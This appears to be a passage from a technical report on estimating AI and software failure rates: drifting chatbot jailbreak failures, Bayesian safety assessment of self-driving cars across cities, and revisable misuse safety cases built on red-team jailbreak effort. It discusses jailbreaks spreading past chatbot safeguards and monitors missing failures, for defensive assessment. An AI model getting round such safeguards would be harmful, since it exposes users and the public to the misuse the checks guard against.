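Another way to let the rate drift is to model its logarithm as a random walk:

log λₜ = log λₜ₋₁ + ωₜ

where each step ωₜ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The logarithm keeps the rate positive and makes the steps proportional, so a doubling is as likely as a halving. The drift variance, σ², sets how far the rate usually moves in a month. With σ = 0.2, a typical step is a rise of about 22% or the equivalent fall. The model assumes that σ stays the same all year and that steps are independent, so a rise this month says nothing about the direction of the next. A jailbreak that spreads for several months and then stops working would break both assumptions.

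*Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (2008) applies a model of this kind to annual US immigration from 1820 to 1960. Immigration counts are large enough to show most real changes from one year to the next. With about one failure a month, the chatbot's counts are too small to show the monthly steps. These are approximate results for four values of σ:

| σ | Typical monthly change | Relative probability of the record | Current rate per million | 95% upper limit |
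|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 172% | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

By the usual 95% standard, an analyst rejects a value of σ only if its relative probability is below about 0.15. The analyst therefore can't rule out either a constant rate or one that typically almost triples or falls by nearly two thirds in a month. Software will still report a single best value of σ, and an analyst who treats it as known will get an interval that is too narrow. The best value can also be exactly zero. Lindqvist gives an example for a related variance, which describes how much failure rates differ between similar systems. With sparse data, an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the true variance is zero.

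An assessor can use other evidence to narrow the range of σ, such as how fast the mix of topics is changing or how much the rates of more common failures vary. Without such evidence, it is better to average over plausible values of σ, or report results for several, than to pick one.

### Failures that share a cause

All these calculations treat failures as independent, apart from any change in the rate. But one jailbreak posted on a forum can lead to many failures in a week. Suppose the five failures in months 11 and 12 all came from one such post. The record then has eight distinct causes instead of 12. If we count each cause once, when it first appeared, the average time falls to 6.9 months and the Laplace statistic to 0.71. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero almost half the time, so little evidence of a trend remains.

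Counting causes is simple and often the best first step, but it needs someone to investigate each failure. It also answers a narrower question. Five people received harmful answers, even if the cause was the same, so a claim about harm to users still has to count all five. The two figures fit together as

failure rate = new causes per conversation × average failures per cause

In the example, 8 causes in 120 million conversations and 1.5 failures per cause give 0.10 failures per million, the same as the pooled estimate, but with more uncertainty. If causes arrive independently, the variance of the total count is the number of causes times the average squared number of failures per cause. Here that is 8 × (7 × 1² + 5²)/8 = 32, compared with 12 under the Poisson model, so the standard error is 63% larger than the Poisson one.

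If nobody knows the causes, the analyst can at least check whether the counts vary more than a Poisson model allows. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, did this for Waymo's handovers to human drivers, using a log-linear trend with miles as the exposure. The handover rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as the model predicted, and after correcting for this, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the right response was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

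The chatbot's record shows no such excess. Its counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.91, and the two should be equal under a Poisson model. With only 12 months, though, even a true variance of 1.5 would be hard to detect. The Lewis-Robinson test corrects the Laplace test for clustering by dividing U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between failures (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is 1 for a Poisson process. If clustering had raised this coefficient to 1.5, U would fall from 2.33 to 1.56, and a value at least that extreme would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

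A negative binomial model accounts for the extra scatter by letting each month's rate vary at random around its average, following a gamma distribution. *Blinded continuous information monitoring of recurrent event endpoints with time trends* (2019) combines this kind of variation with a log-linear trend, for clinical trial patients who differ in how often they have a medical event. If failures average one a month with a variance of 2, the probability of five or more in a month is 3.1%, compared with 0.4% under the Poisson model. An alarm set at five failures using the Poisson model would therefore go off about eight times as often as intended. But in its simplest form, the negative binomial model treats months as independent, so a burst of failures in one month doesn't affect its forecast for the next.

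Self-exciting models, or Hawkes processes, do link them. Each failure temporarily raises the rate of further failures:

rate at time t = μ + Σ α g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over past failures at times tᵢ, α is the average number of further failures each failure directly triggers, and g describes how those failures are spread over time. If α is 0.5, each background failure starts a cluster averaging 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 failures, including itself. Over long periods, the variance of the failure count is four times its mean. This model suits cases where users copy each other's jailbreaks, as users copied requests to Grok.

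Pan and colleagues describe a related model for the perception system of a self-driving car, in which an error in one module can trigger errors in others. Researchers injected errors into the system in a simulator, and this model fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent. The researchers knew which errors they had injected, but a chatbot team rarely knows whether one failure caused another or both had the same outside cause.

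Fitting a self-exciting model also requires the date of each failure, and 12 failures are too few to distinguish a burst from a rising background rate. A self-exciting model with a steady background predicts that the failure rate will fall as the burst in the final months fades, while the log-linear trend predicts that it will almost double by month 15. Tracing the causes of the last seven failures would do more to show which explanation is right than fitting either model.

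### Independence and failure-free records

Dependence between tests also matters when none of them has failed. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic". They considered a system that passes n tests in a row, such as software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Their model has two unknowns: the probability x that a test fails, and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is larger, both failures and successes come in runs.

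When x is small, the chance of passing every test is roughly e^(−n(1−λ)x), so n dependent tests provide only about as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent tests. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent tests without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the same number of tests supports a bound of only 1 in 1,000. If λ is 1, a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

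Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor who is unsure whether the tests are independent, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In their example, the assessor gives a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. As successful tests accumulate, the lowest confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would under independence, then peaks and falls toward zero. It falls because a very long run of successes becomes easier to explain by uniformly easy tests or unnoticed failures than by a reliable system.

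This is a worst case, because the calculation interprets the assessor's doubts as pessimistically as possible. Mild dependence would have a much smaller effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, finds that independence is sometimes a safe assumption. For records with failures, it also shows that restoring confidence takes more testing after consecutive failures than after the same number of isolated ones. Both papers assume that the failure probability stays constant, so neither applies directly to a chatbot whose use is changing.

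### The methods compared

Estimates of the current rate from the chatbot's record range from 0.10 to 0.25 per million. Only the pooled upper limit is below 0.2 per million. All the rates and limits that follow are based on the assumption that failures are independent.

| Method | Result for this record, per million | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate | 0.10, limit 0.16 | The rate has changed |
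| Last four months | 0.20, limit 0.36 | The analyst chose the window after seeing the counts |
| One change-point, date unknown | 0.15, limit 0.28 | The rate drifted or changed more than once |
| CUSUM chart, threshold 3 | Alarm in month 12 | The assumed normal rate is wrong |
| Laplace test | U = 2.33, 2% by chance | Failures cluster, or the rate rises and then falls |
| Log-linear trend | 0.25, limit 0.51 | The analyst extends it past a patch or saturation |
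| Power law | 0.19, limit 0.37 | The clock starts at an arbitrary date |
| Discounted filter, factor 0.8 | 0.16, limit 0.26 | The rate jumps, or no failures occur for a long time |
| Random walk, σ from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.23, limit 0.29 to 0.51 | The analyst treats one value of σ as known |
| Distinct causes, if the last five failures share one | U = 0.71, no clear trend | The reader takes the number of causes for the amount of harm |

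## Self-driving cars and evidence from earlier driving conditions

A company that takes its self-driving cars into a new city has crash records only from other places, where the weather and traffic may differ. Software engineers have long asked how far evidence from one setting supports claims about another, and researchers who study self-driving cars still disagree about the answer.

### Rescaling a bound for ordinary software

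In 2002, Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, worked out how a change in use affects a limit on a program's failure rate. He starts with a worst case. Suppose testers run a program T times, and engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures often won't last long, and one that almost never causes them does little harm. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per run, the probability that it survives T runs and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. Whatever λ is, this can't exceed 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the failure probability per run is therefore below

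N/(eT)

With 10 faults and 10,000 runs, the bound is about 1 in 2,700.

To adjust the bound for new use, an analyst needs the length L(j) of each segment of code, the number of times an average run executes it in testing, q(j), and the same number for the new use, q′(j). Bishop assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. If L is the length of the whole program, the bound then grows by a factor of

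S = Σⱼ (L(j)/L) × q′(j)/q(j)

In his example, a program has three segments of ten lines each. The first always runs, followed by one of two branches.

| Segment | Runs that use it in testing | Runs that use it in new use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Branch A | 99% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Branch B | 1% | 50% | 50 |

The average ratio is 17.2, so a bound of 1 in 2,700 becomes about 1 in 160. If the testers had used both branches equally and the new use were 99% branch A, the average ratio would be 1 and the bound would stay the same. The method combines an old record with new shares of use, as reweighting by user group does, but it requires only the amount of testing each part received, not each part's failure rate.

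Bishop tried the method on two programs with known faults, one of which decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. The factor was 346 when the test inputs came mostly from the middle of their range and the new inputs mostly from the extremes, but it fell to 1.21 for the same new inputs when the test inputs were spread evenly. He simulated changes of use from the faults' measured failure rates, and the program stayed within the rescaled bounds.

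The factor is an average, so the bound could be too low if most of the faults are in branch B. The method also doesn't account for changes that send different values through the same code. This is a serious problem for self-driving cars, because a typical neural network does much the same calculation on a sunny street as on a snowy one. An assessor has to group the car's use by driving conditions instead of by code.

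### The worst case consistent with a few beliefs

In 2013, the fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. This figure comes from a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that considered evidence from road testing alone.

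*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much other evidence could reduce the mileage needed. For example, a car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can check such a system far more thoroughly than a neural network. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence in its prior, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

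In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them. In the main example, the assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor also believes the rate can't be below one per 10¹⁵ miles, because tires and engines can fail.

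If nobody dies in testing, the worst prior puts a 90% probability on a rate of exactly one hundredth of the human rate, and 10% on a rate just above the human one. This makes the good case as bad as the beliefs allow and the bad case as hard to detect as possible. If h is the human rate and g is the goal of one hundredth of it, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver after n miles without a death are

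(0.9/0.1) × e^((h − g)n)

The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so n = ln(19/9)/(h − g), or 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million miles, more than the RAND study requires.

Most of the saving therefore comes from starting at 90%, and the method doesn't test whether that starting belief is justified. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calls the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute". The worst prior depends on the beliefs, the data, the statistical model and the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim can be optimistic for another.

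Zhao and colleagues' method requires a great deal of driving once failures occur. After 43 deaths, it needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that a car's fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, compared with about 5 billion under RAND's approach.

### From one city to another

Zhao and colleagues then suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and its maker wants to use it in city B. The assessor has some confidence that B is no more dangerous for the car than A. The further death-free miles needed in B depend on that confidence:

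| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that B is no worse than A, the car needs 19 million miles in B. With a 20% doubt, it needs more miles in B than it originally needed in A, despite its good record there. This is because the assessor had a direct 90% belief that the car met its goal in A, but for B has only that belief about A and an 80% belief that B is no worse.

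With the 80% belief, very long experience in A eventually increases the mileage needed in B. In the worst case, all of the assessor's 20% doubt is about the possibility that the car is almost perfect in A but slightly worse than a human driver in B. A very long safe record in A makes that possibility more likely relative to the others.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this result with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe that B is at least as safe as A with probability φ, whatever the true failure rate in A is. In their example, more safe driving in A then always increases confidence in B. As the record in A grows, the lowest possible confidence in B after n safe miles there approaches

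φe^(−gn) / (φe^(−gn) + (1 − φ)e^(−hn))

This is the single-city result with φ, the confidence that a change has done no harm, in place of the confidence that the car meets its goal. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that the car meets its goal but 90% sure that the change has done no harm. The car would need to drive 273 million miles if it had no earlier record, but 69 million if it had done enough safe driving before the change.

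The belief that a car is at least as safe as before is easiest to defend after a change to the car. If engineers add an independent safety monitor, the new car should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. But this argument assumes that both cars meet the same mix of situations. An unchanged car may meet difficult situations more often in a new city, so the assessor would need evidence about the city, for example that snow and heavy traffic are no more common there than where the car drove before.

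### One failure rate or several

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to using a single failure rate for every mile. A car could drive millions of safe miles on quiet highways, and a model with one rate would count them as evidence about city streets in the rain. Popov's alternative model tracks the share of miles driven in each condition and the accident rate in that condition, then combines them in a weighted sum. It treats the shares and rates as uncertain and updates them as the cars drive.

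In one of his invented examples, five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident. Before the test, the assessor's beliefs about the mix carry as much weight as 100 miles of driving, ten of them in the most dangerous condition. The cars then spend 127 of their 500 miles in that condition, so its expected share rises to 137/600, or 23%. The assessor's beliefs about the accident rate there are equivalent to 2 accidents in 301 miles. After 127 more safe miles, this becomes 2 in 428. The full results, with the overall rate calculated from Popov's inputs, are:

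| Condition | Share before | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Overall | | | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The expected rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises by 7%. The change in the mix of conditions alone would have raised the overall rate to 3.06, and the change in the rates alone would have lowered it to 1.95.

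The two kinds of model therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same 500 safe miles:

| Confidence that the overall rate is at most | Before the test | After, with a single rate | After, with a rate for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per 1,000 miles | 41% | 56% | 36% |
| 3 per 1,000 miles | 82% | 91% | 76% |

Popov also reports that conservative Bayesian inference gives 54% and 93%, and concludes that the method isn't reliably conservative. But these figures can't be worst cases, because 93% is higher than the 91% from an ordinary single-rate analysis with the same prior. To get 93%, Popov assigned an 82% probability to a rate of 1 per 1,000 miles, while the original prior gives only a 3% chance of a rate that low. If the assessor's only belief is the prior confidence in each limit, the worst case leaves that confidence unchanged, at 41% and 82%. Both are higher than the 36%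 and 76% from Popov's model, so his conclusion still holds.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, answer that the method guarantees a worst case only for the evidence and the statistical model it uses. If Popov had included the driving conditions in the conservative analysis, its result would have been at least as cautious as that of his own model. They defend the mathematics but concede that an assessor who leaves out the driving conditions can be too optimistic.

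Defenders of a single rate can also question whether the 500 miles represent future use. Test teams often seek out difficult conditions, so the 23% share of miles in the worst condition may reflect the test plan rather than how customers will drive. If customers will spend 10% of their miles in that condition, as the assessor first expected, the test results lower the expected rate to 1.95. Popov's model can account for this if the assessor doesn't use test miles to estimate future use. Unrepresentative testing can also make a single-rate model too optimistic, if the test conditions were easier than real use.

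The two approaches also make opposite assumptions about how failure rates in different conditions are related. Popov points out that a single-rate model counts a safe mile in any condition as if the car had driven it in all of them. His own model treats the rates as independent, so a million safe miles on dry roads provide no information about wet ones. The rates are probably partly related, since a faulty brake controller would affect safety on both. Popov suggests modeling this relationship but leaves open how an assessor would estimate its strength.

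### Different risks for identical cars

Even a correct fleet average can hide large differences between cars. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) uses data from the whole fleet for the accident rate in each driving condition, and data from each car for its own mix of conditions. A car with few miles can therefore be assessed using data from thousands of others.

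Of the five cars in the earlier example, one drove 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition, and another drove only 7 there. If we apply the fleet's updated rates to each car's own mileage, the first has an expected 3.2 accidents per 1,000 miles and the second 1.8, although the cars are identical. The fleet as a whole would meet a limit of 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles even though the first car would exceed it.

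Popov argues that manufacturers could use such estimates to restrict or recall only the cars at high risk. He cites Waymo's voluntary recall of its entire robotaxi fleet after an accident in Phoenix as an example of the usual approach. A targeted recall makes sense if the danger comes from where certain cars drive, but not if all the cars share a software fault that any of them could trigger. It also requires accident records that include driving conditions. Popov looked for suitable data in American, British and German accident databases and found none with enough detail.

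### Missing details in failure records

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that details left out of logs can matter even when driving conditions stay the same. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record which of these mistakes the monitor made, while others record only that it failed.

The two kinds of log support the same claims until the first failure, after which the claims can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. It then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence if the assessor takes the type of mistake into account, but appears to need only about a thousandth as many if the assessor ignores the type. An assessor who ignores the type could therefore be far too optimistic while believing the analysis to be conservative.

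Under slightly different beliefs, where the assessor sets a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of mistake, no amount of further success can restore confidence after a single mistake. Under the worst prior, a good monitor may have no chance of making one type of mistake, so a single mistake of that type shows that the monitor isn't good. Few assessors would believe that a good monitor never misses a danger, and setting even a tiny minimum rate for each type removes the problem.

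If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two failures could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. They limit their results to periods between major software updates or changes in driving conditions. Their example log therefore records the software version and conditions such as "urban, day, dry" for every decision, which would let an assessor separate the periods later.

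### Expanding in stages

A developer can also limit the harm from wrong assumptions. Salako and Muhammad describe a 2022 proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini for "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with limited use and expands as evidence of safe operation accumulates. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a minimum probability of operating without failure for a limited future period.

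Past success supports a stage of similar size much better than a sudden large expansion, as a calculation with a formula from Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system will never fail in a given way and has no firm belief about how often it would fail otherwise. Before any use, the probability of getting through the first stage without such a failure is at least 90%. After one stage without a failure, the probability of getting through another of the same length is at least 97.4%, but the minimum is only 92.7% for a stage ten times as long.

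Deploying in stages also limits how many people the system can harm while the assessor is still unsure. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one stage to the next. If the first stage is in sunny suburbs and the second adds a snowy city center, good results in the first are much weaker evidence that the second will be safe. A careful company would increase the number of cars and add new conditions in separate steps, so it could tell which change had caused a problem.

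### Waymo and the human comparison

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. Even with no deaths in 20 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the fatality rate would have been about 14 times the human rate. Assessors therefore look at more frequent events, such as crashes of any kind or takeovers by the test driver. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues used Waymo's record of takeovers for forecasting, but they warned against using it to measure safety. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, and a driver may also miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the cars improve, drivers may pay less attention, so takeovers could become rarer partly because supervision has worsened.

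Crashes are a more direct measure, but their frequency depends on where the cars drive. Waymo has since expanded to more cities and to freeways, and it adjusts the human crash rates it uses for comparison to the places where its cars operate. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a robotaxi company moves from 10% freeway driving to 50%, while every rate within each type of road stays the same:

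| Crashes per million miles | Robotaxi | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Freeways | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Overall, 10% freeway | 1.88 | 3.7 |
| Overall, 50% freeway | 1.40 | 2.5 |

The robotaxi's crash rate falls by a quarter, although the car is no safer on either type of road. Compared with the old human rate of 3.7, it would seem to have 62% fewer crashes than human drivers. Compared with the adjusted rate of 2.5, it has 44% fewer, down from 49% before the expansion. The gap has narrowed because the robotaxi now also drives on freeways, where its advantage over human drivers is smaller.

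Adjusting for location doesn't remove every difference between human and robotaxi driving conditions. A human crash rate for the same streets may still average over all hours and weather, while a robotaxi service may be busiest on weekend nights or may stop running in storms. The combined crash rate can also hide poor performance in a new city that accounts for a small share of the miles, so an assessor needs separate figures for each city as well as the total.

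### What carries over to language models

A chatbot developer can use much of this directly. It can log the kind of request and the type of failure, test rare but dangerous uses more often than they occur in practice, and expand to new groups of users in stages. It can also combine the failure rate for each kind of request across all users with the mix of requests from one school or hospital, as Popov does for individual cars. A hospital where half the questions are about medicine doses would then get its own estimate instead of the average for all customers.

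Chatbots also accumulate usage much faster than cars. With more than a billion weekly users, ChatGPT probably handles 275 million conversations within a few days. But a dangerous answer is easier to miss than a fatal crash, so a developer can't treat 275 million conversations as free of failures just because nobody has complained.

The strong starting beliefs are harder to transfer to chatbots. Zhao and colleagues justify their 90% confidence partly by citing simple backup systems that engineers can verify. A chatbot's safeguards are often language models themselves, and expert testers have often found ways past them, so a developer could hardly claim to be 90% sure before release that the safeguards meet a very strict target.

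Self-driving cars operate within defined limits on roads, weather and traffic, and a car should detect when it is outside those limits and stop safely. A chatbot, by contrast, accepts almost any text, and a user can disguise a forbidden request as an ordinary one. Its developer can switch off certain tools or make it refuse certain subjects, but the chatbot then has to identify what the user wants, and attackers try to prevent that.

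The accident rate for an unchanged self-driving car on a wet street at night may stay fairly steady for years, because rain doesn't adapt to interfere with the car's cameras. Jailbreaks, however, spread from user to user, and a new one can make an AI system's good record misleading. In Popov's model, earlier successes with the same kind of request would still count as evidence, so the estimated failure rate would remain too low until enough new failures accumulated.

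Attackers also undermine the belief that new conditions are no worse than old ones. A new city might be easier or harder for a self-driving car, but nobody chose its conditions to cause crashes. People share a new jailbreak because it works better than the ones the developer has already blocked. Once a new technique appears, an assessor of hostile use would therefore need to give the safeguards' earlier successes much less weight and test the safeguards against that technique directly.

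## Safety claims that must be revised as use changes

A safety claim is an assertion that some measure of risk stays below a limit. The evidence for it comes from past users and attackers, so an old claim may describe conditions that no longer exist. Engineers support such claims with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help amateurs cause large-scale harm, and planned for its risk estimate to change during deployment.

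### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

The claim in the safety case is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold T. The attackers considered are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts write a set of harmful requests like those a novice would need to make. A red team, whose members earn money by getting past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The results give a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. The developer doesn't ban testers' accounts, because that would slow the search for jailbreaks. Instead, a second red team estimates how long bans would have delayed the testers, and the developer adds that time to their hours.

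A model of the attackers turns these hours into risk. If novices make a attempts a year and each success causes damage D, the expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. Safeguards slow them down. If some amount of work takes time t with an unprotected assistant, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes extra time E, then

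p(t + E) with safeguards = p(t) without safeguards

The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

In a hypothetical case with ten attempts a year, safeguards triple the time that any amount of work takes, so three months of work achieve what one month would without them.

| Time a novice invests | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
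|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.035 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The protected assistant adds 0.035 successes a year, and the unprotected one would add 0.525.

### Inputs that drift

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. If attempts double, so does the uplift, to 0.07. They also assume that a newly released jailbreak does not change how often people try. That is doubtful, since an easy method may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, as Grok's public image editing seems to have done. Attackers may also switch from a competitor that has strengthened its safeguards. Nobody has a reliable count of attempts, and any error in a, the assumed number, causes a proportional error in the estimated uplift.

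The effort a jailbreak takes can matter more. Suppose attackers share tips that halve the extra time E. A novice who works for six months then has a 10% chance of success, the same as after three months without safeguards. One who works for three months has the same chance as after six weeks without safeguards, say 2%. The uplift rises to 0.125, 3.6 times its original level, because the more persistent novices become much more likely to succeed. A universal jailbreak that removed the extra time would raise it 15-fold.

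The red team keeps working after release to track this effort. Its members can search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers could. Each new result changes the curve for E and therefore the risk estimate. If the forecast approaches T, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

The third input is the time to respond. Clymer and colleagues allow one month, which they call arbitrary. In their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, the risk takes three months to exceed T because novices need time to exploit the jailbreak. The safety case counts the one month from when the developer identifies the danger, so the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. A red team that watched only Reddit would have missed that deadline for the jailbreaks that took 142 days to get there from Discord.

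Developers can also overlook faults in their own safeguards. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low". An eleven-month delay would use up the margin in the simulation several times over.

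The approach suits harms that take weeks or months of work. A month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so it is more useful for showing which changes would matter most than for proving that the risk is below T.

### The wording of a claim about the failure rate

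A claim about a failure rate can go out of date in the same way, so it matters whether the claim is about the past, present or future. Suppose the developer of the chatbot with the hypothetical 12-month record wants to claim a rate below 0.2 severe failures per million conversations.

| Claim | 95% upper bound per million | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The average over the past 12 months was below 0.2 | 0.162 | Yes |
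| The current rate is below 0.2 | 0.361, from the last four months | No |
| Next quarter's rate will be below 0.2 | None without an assumption about change | No |

All three would probably appear in a press release as "fewer than 0.2 severe failures per million conversations". The first matches the record but describes the past. The second may still be true, since the estimate for the last four months is 0.20, but the evidence is too weak to show it.

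The third claim also needs a limit on how much the rate can rise. If the developer allows for a 50% rise, the bound on the current rate can be no higher than 0.2/1.5, or 0.133. With 40 million conversations in four months, this permits at most one failure, but the record has eight. Allowing for a 2.5-fold rise, the largest shift in OpenAI's replays of conversations from a few weeks apart, would require a bound of 0.08. Four months of data could support that bound only if they contained no failures.

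Whoever makes the claim must also specify which failures it counts. The bound of 0.162 covers only failures that reviewers confirmed. If they found only half of all failures, the bound on the true rate would be about 0.32. The 12-month claim holds for all severe failures only if reviewers catch at least 81% of them (0.162/0.2).

A limit on the failure rate doesn't limit the total harm, as the surge in Grok's images showed. A developer who worries about the number of victims therefore also needs a claim about volume.

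### A limit for every kind of use

One way to keep a safety claim valid as the mix of uses changes is to bound the failure rate for each kind of use. The overall rate is an average of these rates, weighted by each use's share, so if none of them exceeds 0.2 per million, the overall rate can't either. ChatGPT's shift from work to personal use could not invalidate such a claim just by changing the shares.

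Enough evidence is hard to collect. By the rule of three, each kind needs 15 million conversations without a failure. A subject that makes up 1% of the chatbot's traffic gets 100,000 conversations a month, so this would take more than 12 years. A claim that covers ten kinds needs about 26 million conversations for each to keep the combined chance of error at 5%. Testers can generate extra conversations on rare subjects, but those may differ from what real users write.

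A cheaper claim sets different limits for different kinds and caps the share of the riskier ones. Suppose questions about medicine doses have a limit of 2 failures per million and may make up at most 5% of use, while everything else has a limit of 0.1. The overall rate is then at most

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.195 per million

With 10 million conversations a month, the developer could support both limits in just under four months, if neither kind had a failure. Each limit uses a 97.5% bound, so that the two together give at least 95% confidence. But the claim no longer holds for every mix of use. If dose questions reached 6% of use, its limits would allow an overall failure rate of 0.214.

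Both versions fail when a new kind of use appears, because the record contains no evidence about it. If the chatbot starts to accept photos and fails in one photo conversation in a thousand, those conversations add 0.1 failures per million, half the allowance, when they are only 0.01% of the total. The developer should therefore test a new use before it becomes common.

The limits also do not protect against a new jailbreak that raises the rate within an existing kind of use, so the developer still has to watch for attacks.

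### Conditions, dates and triggers

A developer can write these assumptions into the claim itself. For the chatbot, after a long enough record without failures, it might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit | Fewer than 0.2 confirmed severe failures per million conversations |
| Profile | Text conversations with adults, at most 5% of them about doses |
| Expiry date | March 31 |
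| Indicators | Daily share of dose questions, and red-team hours needed for a jailbreak |
| Triggers for revision | Dose questions above 4.5%, a jailbreak in under ten hours, or any new type of input |
| Response | Restrict the affected use or withdraw the claim within a month |

The trigger for dose questions is below the 5% cap because the developer needs time to act. If the share of these questions can grow by half a percentage point a month and a response takes a month, the trigger has to be at 4.5%. Faster growth or a slower response would require a lower trigger. Grok's use on X changed within days, so a service with public sharing would need either a much lower trigger or the ability to switch off a feature the same day.

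The expiry date covers changes that no indicator detects. For example, people might start to confide more in the chatbot while discussing the same subjects. When the date arrives, the developer has to support the claim with new data even if nothing has triggered an alarm. The date can't replace the indicators, because a jailbreak released in January could do most of its damage before March 31.

An indicator is only as accurate as the measurement behind it. If the classifier that counts dose questions misses half of them, a measured 4.5% is really 9%. The team should check the classifier against a human-labeled sample and repeat the check whenever the mix of users changes.

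### Costs and loopholes

A developer that revises its safety claims often could avoid ever being shown wrong. If failures rise, it can announce a new limit or a narrower definition and call the old claim obsolete. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company.

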